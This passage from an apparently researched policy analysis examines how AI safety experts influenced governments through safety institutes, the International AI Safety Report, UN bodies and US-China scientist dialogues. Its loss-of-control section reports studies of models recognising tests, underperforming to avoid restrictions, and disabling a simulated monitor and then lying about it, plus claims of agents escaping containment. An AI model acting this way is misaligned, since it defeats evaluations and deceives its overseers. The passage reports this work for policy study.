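| Experts have access to decision makers | Met | Met in Britain, though company heads had the best access in 2023 |
| The field has respected data and suitable norms | Met, with data on bias and machine error | Partly met: institutes measure dangerous abilities, but nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe |
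| Experts act early or in technical stages | Met | Met at Bletchley and Seoul, less so at later summits |
| Experts are credible and more cohesive than their rivals | Fairly well met | Doubtful, given the disputes over causes and remedies |

Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and so belonged to the community under study. The paper asserts that the community's members share causal beliefs and tests of validity, but offers little evidence for this. It also uses a much looser definition of membership than Haas's, counting campaigners, students and engineers, so its results apply to a broad movement.

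Belfield's predictions have held up quite well. Belfield warned that the experts' window of influence "may be shrinking" as the issue lost its novelty and became more political. The window widened greatly in 2023, then narrowed for roughly those reasons. Belfield also recognized that technical breakthroughs, including in language models, could keep presenting governments with new problems. Kalish found a similar sequence in the United States, where the Biden administration was receptive at first, but rivalry and deregulation later dominated.

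The results of the earlier campaigns were an even better guide to what followed. By 2020 the AI community had put autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda but had not won a ban. The experts' record on catastrophic risk between 2023 and 2026 is similar, at least at the summits.

Belfield also attributed the community's success to its bargaining power, since skilled AI researchers were scarce and hard for companies to replace. That scarcity helped the British institute too, because hiring respected people from the leading laboratories made the companies more willing to trust it. The scarcity also means the institute must keep competing for staff with firms that can pay far more.

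### Which gains lasted

The experts' most secure gain is access to government, at least in Britain. Their advice has reached the centre of government under Sunak and Burnham, and the institute kept working under Keir Starmer in between, although individual advisers lost their posts. The experts partly succeeded in setting the agenda. Catastrophic risk remains a subject of British policy, but the summit series that began with it has moved on to other subjects. Their influence on official wording was the least durable. Their account of the danger was prominent at Bletchley and Seoul but had dropped out of the summits' main priorities by Paris, fifteen months after Bletchley.

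The institutes have lasted better than the declarations, as Adler and Haas would expect. The British institute also passes the test of having changed a decision, because OpenAI repaired GPT-5 after its findings, but there is less evidence that it has changed a government's decision. It also serves aims that ministers held before they met any safety researcher, such as British leadership and good relations with AI firms, which may help explain why three governments kept it.

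The Bletchley summit produced no binding rules, so nothing agreed there legally prevented companies from withdrawing their models from testing. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, which would have given the AI Security Institute legal backing, but had not introduced a bill a year later. The institute is still a directorate of the science department, so a minister could probably merge or close it without asking Parliament.

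## The International AI Safety Report as a source of shared knowledge

The Bletchley summit also began the most serious attempt so far to give governments a shared set of facts about AI risk. Countries at the summit agreed to support a scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio has chaired from the start. Such work matters a lot in Haas's theory, because he expected governments' policies to converge once their experts had accepted the same findings. The International AI Safety Report contains many accepted findings about what AI systems can do and about harms that have already happened. It contains far fewer about the probability of catastrophe, and its writers are not allowed to recommend policies.

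### Who writes it and who has the last word

The British government commissioned the Report, and the secretariat is in its AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, supplies some of the staff. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on the scope and wording. Governments each nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

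Britain wrote these rules for the first report only, but the division of labour has lasted. More than 30 writers produced the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second. The Chinese company Zhipu reviewed the first but is not listed as a reviewer of the second.

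The contributors include people who doubt the alarm about AI. Sayash Kapoor helped write both editions, and Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich advised on both. Dietterich had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because of its assumptions. Yann LeCun contributed to neither edition. The range of contributors makes the Report harder to dismiss as the work of one camp, but none of them has to endorse every sentence. The first edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government that supported it.

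### Which governments took part

Thirty countries nominated panel members for the first edition, and 29 did so for the second. The 29 are:

- Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine
- Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
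- Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico

The missing country is the United States. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department sat on the panel for the first edition. Bengio has confirmed that the Americans commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the final text. It is unclear whether they disliked the content or were withdrawing from international agreements, as they did from the Paris climate accord and the World Health Organization around the same time. The second edition's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" makes the loss easy to miss. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the exact count as 29 countries plus the UN, the OECD and the EU.

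Some nominees work at universities, and others are officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser and France's national coordinator for AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice, panel members are to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. This is close to Haas's account of experts bringing a shared view home to their governments. But nominating someone requires almost nothing of a government and does not commit it to accepting the findings.

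### A yearly report on a fast-moving field

Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 for the Seoul summit and the first full edition, by 96 experts, in January 2025. The full edition was already partly out of date. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced that its o3 model had beaten every earlier model on several hard tests. Bengio (2025) added a note to *International AI Safety Report* admitting that until recently he had thought one of these results was out of reach. He asked readers to remember that AI had gained new abilities since the risk assessments were written.

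The team then began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities and their risks in October, and the second covered safeguards in November. The second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, and uses evidence published before December 2025. No further update seems to have followed by early December 2026, so the newest evidence in the Report is about a year old.

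The second edition is also narrower than the first, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as catastrophic risks. The second concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. It focuses on these risks because scientists understand them least, so policymakers most need help with them. That is a sensible reason, but the narrower focus moved the Report away from some of the subjects on which experts agree most.

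### What the writers treat as settled

The International AI Safety Report distinguishes between harms for which there is good evidence, questions that nobody has enough data to answer, and questions on which experts interpret the same evidence differently. The second edition's main findings fall into these categories roughly as follows.

| Subject | Established | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | People use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent | Uncertain: how common this is |
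| Hacking | Criminals and groups linked to states use AI in their operations | Uncertain: whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | Uncertain: how far the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds attackers back |
| Jobs | People have adopted AI quickly in some countries and slowly in others | Disputed: whether new jobs will make up for those lost |
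| Loss of control | Systems available in 2025 lacked the necessary abilities | Disputed: whether it could ever happen |
| Progress to 2030 | Abilities kept improving in 2025 | Uncertain: whether progress will slow, continue or speed up |

The October update cites a study in which language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at solving problems in virology laboratory procedures. It also warns that many studies of biological risk have had no peer review or independent replication. The rules allow such sources because the field moves quickly. The bibliography marks work by AI companies with an asterisk so that readers can treat it with more caution.

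The summaries, which are probably all that most ministers read, are less careful in places. The October update reports that an AI system in a competition found 77% of "synthetic" flaws, meaning flaws made for the test. The February summary gives the figure as 77% of "the vulnerabilities present in real software". This suggests that AI can find three quarters of the flaws in ordinary programs, which the competition did not test.

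### How the account of losing control changed

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It is the risk most closely tied to the fear of extinction, so it is a good test of whether the Report is building agreement where the theory requires it.

| Point | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Ranges from "implausible" to "likely to occur" | Ranges from "implausible" to likely enough to "merit attention" |
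| Existing systems | "Not capable of undermining human control" | "Early signs of relevant capabilities", at levels too low to cause it |
| Conditions for it to happen | A system has the abilities and uses them | A system also needs a setting that gives it the opportunity |
| Noticing a test | One of several abilities that might matter | Models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests" |
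| Problem for policymakers | Preparing for a risk that is "unusually ambiguous" | The same, in the same words |

The evidence on testing changed most. In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report relied heavily on trials of OpenAI's o1 model. An outside group commissioned by OpenAI found that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, which means pursuing a goal by evading oversight. By October 2025 "a small number of studies" had found models recognising a test and misleading the people running it. Four months later the Report stated that models regularly recognised tests. It cited experiments in which models scored worse on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In another experiment, researchers told a model to reach its goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what it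 had done.

These results matter because governments and companies rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The International AI Safety Report also gave reasons for calm. Most of the evidence came from artificial laboratory settings. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers to copy themselves onto. But the length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

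The third condition, the setting, is the most useful addition for policy. The International AI Safety Report divides it into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has more opportunities to copy itself than a customer service chatbot, which has few. A government could regulate access and permissions without first settling whether machines will develop goals of their own, the question that divides the experts.

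The second edition describes expert concern about loss of control in weaker terms than the first, although the evidence had grown stronger. The first edition mentions experts who consider loss of control likely, while the second mentions only experts who consider it likely enough to deserve attention. The change may only reflect tighter editing. The second edition gives no probability for loss of control and still reports that opinion "varies greatly". Experts had learned more from a year of research about how control might fail, but their disagreement about the likelihood of failure had not visibly narrowed.

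The February edition described persistence and evasion mainly as behaviours seen in laboratories. In September 2026, however, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to evade detection. A government that relied only on the February edition in late 2026 would have underestimated how serious these behaviours had become.

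### The rule against recommendations

The writers may describe risks and safeguards, but they must stay neutral on policy. This rule helps keep the coalition together because China, India and Britain, which want different things from AI regulation, could each nominate an expert without endorsing another country's laws. It also protects the scientists, since a minister who dislikes regulation cannot easily dismiss the findings as a campaign for it. However, neutrality was not enough to keep the United States in the coalition once its government lost interest.

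For Haas, causal beliefs included a view of which policies would change the outcome. The Report explains how AI systems could cause harm, but only partly covers which policies would prevent it. It assesses technical measures and concludes, for example, that several layers of safeguards work better than one. It does not say whether governments should require layered safeguards by law, or whether a licence, a pause or a treaty would reduce the danger. At the corresponding point in the ozone talks, expert panels were telling governments which chemicals could be replaced by industry.

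Dropping the rule would not fill the gap by itself, because much of the necessary evidence does not exist. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) introduced the November update on safeguards by conceding that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. The second edition could not identify the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to justify mandatory safeguards, so experts who were free to recommend a threshold would still have had to guess where to put it.

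Bengio gets around the rule by speaking for himself. He told the Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat and must act, and he has signed appeals for binding limits. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview before the New Delhi summit, he said that the slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He did not expect treaties from the summit. This separation of roles is legitimate, and probably unavoidable for someone with his beliefs. But he has the final say over a neutral text while being among the best-known advocates of one side, and a hostile government can use that against the text. The best answer to this objection is that the writers and advisers include sceptics.

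### Two other designs

When it announced the rules, the British government said it had taken inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988. But it left out the IPCC's most distinctive step, in which governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that delegates edit each line and the scientists can veto a change that misstates the science. Once governments have endorsed the summary, they are not supposed to reopen its findings in UN climate negotiations.

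The UN General Assembly established its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed 40 members for a three-year term starting in February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, lists two members each from the United States, China and Germany. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the governments' meeting in Geneva.

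| Feature | International AI Safety Report | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of scientists | The chair appoints the writers | Governments and organisations nominate, and a bureau of experts selects | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Final wording | The chair decides | Governments and scientists agree the summary line by line | The founding resolution left the procedure open |
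| Scope | Risks from the most capable AI | Climate science, impacts and responses | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI in general |
| Frequency | Two full editions in 13 months, with updates | Six full assessments since 1988 | Annual, with shorter briefs |

Line-by-line approval would make it harder for governments to ignore the findings later, since their own delegates would have accepted each sentence. But it would also have let the US government delay or dilute the second edition. Because no such approval was required, the other countries could publish the edition without the United States. Speed also matters, because a text that took years to negotiate would describe AI systems that nobody used any more.

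Bommasani reports the criticism that the IPCC, in seeking consensus, favours expected outcomes that scientists can quantify and plays down extreme ones. In AI, experts disagree most about extreme outcomes such as extinction, so a text that every government had to approve might well leave them out. Even after approving the IPCC's findings, governments have not adopted climate policies that match them.

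The UN panel has the broadest political base of the AI bodies, but its rules are less settled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes this to governments adopting a vague resolution after they failed to agree on detailed principles. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests a middle course, in which a council could change the wording and approve the annual report by a two-thirds majority, with dissent recorded in footnotes. This would prevent any single state from blocking a finding, though a large enough bloc could still remove one.

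Critics have focused on the members' interests. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* calls for itemised public declarations of interest. This would go further than the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews confidential declarations. The demand is reasonable because companies employ many of the field's experts and pay for much of its research.

The UN panel's findings cover seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety and culture. Its statements on catastrophic risk resemble those of the International AI Safety Report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Two international bodies now give governments a similar warning, but Bengio heads both, so the second warning should not count as independent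 confirmation of the first.

### A conference as the place to reach agreement

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who helped write both editions of the International AI Safety Report, thinks AI policy lacks a way for scientists to reach agreement. Researchers already produce evidence, and the Report is the best existing synthesis of it, but a synthesis can only record agreement that already exists. Bommasani would keep the Report for that purpose and give the job of building agreement to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024.

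The proposal starts with three trials that require few resources. A standing working group would look for points of agreement throughout the year and report at the conference. A special track would invite papers that compare conflicting results or survey what researchers believe. Public debates would address disputed questions, with surveys before and after to see whether anyone had changed their mind.

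Bommasani suggests starting with two technical questions that laws already depend on. The first is which tests of AI models are good enough. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to use "state of the art" evaluations, but scientists have not agreed on which ones qualify. The second is how to decide which models a law should cover. The Biden administration set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation. Some researchers defend such thresholds, some call them a poor guide to risk, and others would combine them with different measures.

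Some researchers will object that a scientific conference should stay out of politics, but Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers and has often widened its scope. A more serious objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani answers that climate scientists once disagreed strongly too, and that people with opposite forecasts can still agree on what to measure and how to reduce their uncertainty.

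That answer is persuasive for tests and thresholds but weaker for extinction risk, because the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration expected even their best questions to narrow their disagreement only slightly. Size is also a problem, since Haas's communities were small groups whose members could settle disputes among themselves, and a survey of thousands would measure opinion without resolving anything. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, which Bommasani thinks it can manage through rules on conflicts of interest. Even so, the proposal addresses the main reason AI safety researchers don't meet Haas's definition, which is that they have no agreed way to decide who is right. An accepted set of tests would be a modest start, and regulators could use it immediately.

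### Citation and influence

An official who cites the Report has at least noticed it, but the Report has influenced that official only if they decided something differently because of it. Bengio's team timed the two editions for summits, which allow a fairly direct comparison between the attention the Report received and what governments then did.

The French and Indian governments both endorsed the Report in print, then focused the summits they hosted on other things. In a joint foreword to the first edition, French and British ministers promised to keep up the momentum towards scientific consensus. At the Paris summit a few weeks later, the organisers relegated discussion of the Report to a back room, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. In a foreword to the second edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities".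 He also singled out two of the safety researchers' own ideas, capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a specific ability. Yet the New Delhi declaration that month left safety out. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the summit as a shift from safety towards the spread and adoption of AI.

Official bodies and state media have also helped to circulate the report. The Australian government summarises the second edition and names its panel member in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page last updated in June 2026. China Daily, a state newspaper, covered the same edition and quoted one of its lead writers. This publicity makes the findings available to officials in countries with very different politics, a necessary step in the theory, but it is not evidence that any of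 those officials changed a policy.

The Report's first full edition cannot have caused the EU's AI Act, because the EU had adopted the Act before that edition appeared. By 2026 the Report noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn safety practices into law, so some of the influence ran from legislators to the Report.

The Report's influence on later laws is harder to judge because almost everything in it comes from earlier research. A legislator who adopts a capability threshold could have taken the idea from a paper, a company's safety policy or a colleague. A citation would help to identify the source, but only drafts or testimony from before and after publication could show that the Report changed a provision.

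One of the report's more distinctive ideas is the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early on weak evidence and waiting until it is too late. The spread of this idea can be partly traced. In July 2026, Xinhua reported that the UN panel had warned governments that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. The idea had reached a body created by all UN members, but Bengio co-chairs that body, so he probably brought it with him.

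## Dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists

Haas expected experts to spread their ideas abroad by meeting colleagues who advise other governments. For AI, the best-known meetings of this kind are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought Western and Chinese scientists together five times since October 2023. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments and a channel for reporting incidents. The order of events fits the theory, but there is only strong evidence linking the scientists to a new Chinese safety institute. The evidence linking them to Chinese policy is weaker, and there is almost none linking them to the presidents' agreement.

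### How a track-two dialogue is supposed to work

Diplomats call talks between governments "track one" and talks between unofficial participants from different countries "track two". Track two is useful when governments distrust each other, because a scientist can admit in private that a rival's fear is reasonable, or suggest a limit on both countries' technology, without committing anyone. If the scientists agree on something, they explain it to their own officials, who would be suspicious of the same idea from a foreigner. By the time officials of the two countries meet, they share an account of the problem. The usual model is the arms control discussions between Soviet and American scientists during the Cold War.

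Any of these steps can fail. The participants may have agreed before they arrived. They may have no access to officials at home, or may tell officials only what those officials already think. Governments may also open talks for their own reasons and never look at the scientists' proposals.

### Five meetings and a change of emphasis

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park near Oxford on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, supports the dialogues. Participants issued a joint statement at each one, and their main concern has changed over time.

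| Meeting | Danger stressed | What the scientists proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated research and governance, including registration of the most capable models and tracking of AI incidents |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or launch cyberattacks | Red lines prohibiting the development of such systems |
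| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophes that would cross borders | Emergency agreements and institutions, safety guarantees from developers, research on verifying safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes their control | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring, verifiable red lines with an international body behind them, systems designed to be safe from the start |
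| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological misuse by non-state actors | Cooperation between states against such misuse |

The scientists had access to officials in China. On the second day in Beijing they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed the statement. After the Shanghai meeting the scientists again met senior officials and executives. In Venice, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined them, and they presented their proposals to a group of policymakers. In their accounts of the four meetings, the organisers mention no comparable session with senior American officials. The mechanism requires officials in both capitals to listen, and the scientists' access seems to have been weaker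 in Washington.

The emphasis in London on non-state actors makes diplomatic sense. Neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist group makes a pathogen or a criminal gang shuts down hospitals, so they could cooperate against those threats without resolving the experts' dispute over how likely AI is to escape control. A rule against such escapes, by contrast, would restrict the models on which the two countries are competing.

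However, their interests align less neatly than this suggests. Terrorists can run any model whose weights have been released, and many of the leading developers of such models are Chinese. Bengio has warned that releasing the weights of ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, disputed this in February 2025. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems. Two participants in the same dialogue therefore disagreed publicly about releasing weights, the issue that matters most for misuse. Fu's position suited Chinese developers, while Bengio's suited the safety researchers' own programme. The London theme also makes the scientists' influence harder to prove, because governments were worried about terrorists long before AI scientists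 advised them.

Critics often say that such dialogues select people who already agree, and this is partly true of IDAIS. All four conveners were worried about advanced AI before they met, and none of the prominent sceptics, such as Yann LeCun or Arvind Narayanan, signed the first three statements. A joint warning from this group shows that concern exists in both countries, but showing that the meetings changed anyone's mind would require evidence of what participants believed before and after. Persuasion is only part of the purpose, though. People who already share a fear can still use the meetings to work out common terms and learn which proposals the other side could take back to its own country.

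### Scientists with a way into government

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the Chinese participants, among whom four scientists stand out. The paper, written for the Carnegie Endowment, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents.

| Scientist | Main position | Advisory roles and connections |
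|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing and China's only Turing Award winner | Xi Jinping praised his scientific work in a public letter |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean at Tsinghua, former president of the technology company Baidu | Senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report |
| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | External adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; former chair of an advisory body to the science ministry |
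| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Member of a national committee on AI governance; sat on a UN advisory body and briefed the Security Council |

These scientists have also given their warnings in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He would have had little reason to say this to a Chinese audience if he only wanted to please foreigners.

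Academics in China are a normal source of policy ideas and often advise party leaders directly. But their independence is limited, because university presidents are generally party officials who keep research in line with national goals. That makes it harder to tell whether the experts influenced the government or served a policy it had already chosen.

Western scientists cannot have introduced Beijing to the principle of human control over AI at the IDAIS meetings, because Chinese documents contained it before the first meeting. In 2019 Fu Ying led the drafting of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable, and in 2021 the advisory body under Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Ideas also moved from China to Western scientists. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, that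 described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later the scientists in Venice centred their joint statement on the same phrase.

### How China got its own safety institute

The influence of foreign contacts is easiest to see in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders present as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Singer and colleagues argue that the extinction-risk statement, the Oxford dialogue and Bletchley made catastrophic risk a more respectable subject in China. The first two institutes then opened in late 2023 and gave Chinese experts a specific model to copy.

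In June 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre, held a conference with Western guests. Max Tegmark, an American physicist who had signed the Oxford statement, raised the subject of safety institutes, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about creating one. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some set up websites on which they claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The founders eventually avoided choosing among them by making CnAISDA a network of existing universities, research centres and bodies under the industry ministry.

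Sources differ on when CnAISDA was founded, partly because it took shape gradually. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to the association's Chinese name. Singer and colleagues date the launch to February 2025, when its backers presented it alongside the Paris summit. Fu wrote in a newspaper article that the association had government support, but nobody has said publicly which ministry provided it.

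The launch document is the best evidence that ideas from the dialogues reached a Chinese institution. It calls for scientific consensus on red lines, which the scientists had proposed in Beijing, and for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could threaten humanity, which were discussed at one of the sessions in Venice. Xue and Yao, who had both signed the Beijing and Venice statements, could have carried these ideas. Xue's institute hosted the launch together with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, which Yao heads.

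However, this path ends at CnAISDA, a body that the experts helped to build and that the government has given little to do. When Singer and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website seemed to exist only in English. It represented China abroad and did not test Chinese models, although some of its members did. The British institute, by comparison, had a £50 million annual budget and more than 100 staff.

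CnAISDA's English and Chinese texts also differ. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. The English version of its launch document calls for thresholds, but the Chinese version calls only for early warning about dangerous systems. A threshold sets a point at which somebody must act, so the drafters promised foreign readers something more specific. The differences may only reflect loose translation, but they fit the view of Singer and colleagues that the party backed CnAISDA mainly to secure a seat in international discussions. Singer and colleagues also think that several of the association's leading experts sincerely fear catastrophe, which is compatible with the party using them for its own purpose.

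### Chinese policy on losing control of AI

China has had binding rules on AI for longer than most countries, but they address other dangers. The government began to regulate recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes the following year. Since 2023 it has required providers of generative AI to carry out safety evaluations, chiefly to keep politically sensitive material out of the answers. These rules protect the party's control of information, which was a priority long before people worried about losing control of AI. Officials also softened the 2023 rules between the draft and the final version, to encourage innovation while the economy recovered from the pandemic. Under the test set out earlier, such duties do not count as evidence of the safety experts' influence, however strict they are.

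Official language has moved closer to the experts' concerns since 2024. That July the party's Central Committee set the goal of a system to supervise AI safety, and listed it among public-safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that the group behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. The wording resembles what the scientists proposed in Venice, but governments also speak of warning systems and emergency response when they prepare for floods and epidemics, so Chinese officials did not need AI scientists to supply those terms.

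The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024, matches the scientists' concerns more closely. It warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The scientists in Beijing had included self-copying and power-seeking in their red lines six months earlier. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added preventing loss of control to the framework's guiding principles. The warning is stronger evidence of influence than a general call for safe AI, because it includes part of the experts' causal explanation. It does not show that IDAIS was the source, since safety researchers had written about self-copying and power-seeking for years and Chinese officials could have read about them elsewhere. The framework is also voluntary.

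Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance under the guidance of the industry ministry. The alliance modelled these on the commitments that developers made at the Seoul summit, which only three Chinese firms had joined. More Chinese firms thus accepted the idea once a domestic body offered its own version. According to Singer and colleagues, safety ideas can cross political borders in this way without a treaty, provided that they don't conflict with national interests.

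More binding rules may follow. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Singer and colleagues had guessed in 2025 that this agency might be the unnamed backer of CnAISDA. If they were right, the experts had a connection to the agency that announced the plans, but nobody has shown that the experts used it. It is also unclear whether the standards will cover loss of control, since "safety" in Chinese AI policy has usually included political content.

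The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

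The essay bears on the suspicion that Beijing uses safety language mainly for diplomatic ends. The suspicion is reasonable, because talk of a danger to all humanity supports a demand that China be included in every forum. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, presented talks with the United States as part of building a stable relationship between equals and repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, the ministry replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive "small circles", according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

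But *Qiushi*'s main readers are party members, and diplomacy alone would explain warnings to them less well than statements to foreigners. The essay therefore suggests that concern about losing control has become acceptable, perhaps even expected, inside the party. This evidence is not conclusive. The essay is about global governance, so it also supports China's diplomatic position, and an article in a party journal does not bind companies. The essay also followed a year of alarming incidents and warnings, which could have prompted it without IDAIS.

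### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments first discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but the talks then lapsed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to start a new round on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's commerce ministry said the first exchange took place that September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and concentrated on an incident channel in the weekend meetings before Xi's visit.

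American officials announced their plan for the channel before the two presidents met. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, notes that Xi's visit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its list of results late that night, and China published its own the next day.

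The lists agree on the substance but differ on what to call the technology. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, under which the two sides will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet next in November, and establish a channel for AI incidents. That text uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so his use of it is not evidence that he has adopted the safety researchers' view.

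Neither text explains what counts as an incident or what one government would have to tell the other. The term might cover any AI agent that broke out of a company's test environment, or only one that damaged the other country's power grid. The difference matters because a government that reports an accident early also reveals what its companies can build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

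In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent called the dialogue new and said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance it, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange planned for November. In October, the Chinese foreign ministry had declined to give a date or the delegates' rank and referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

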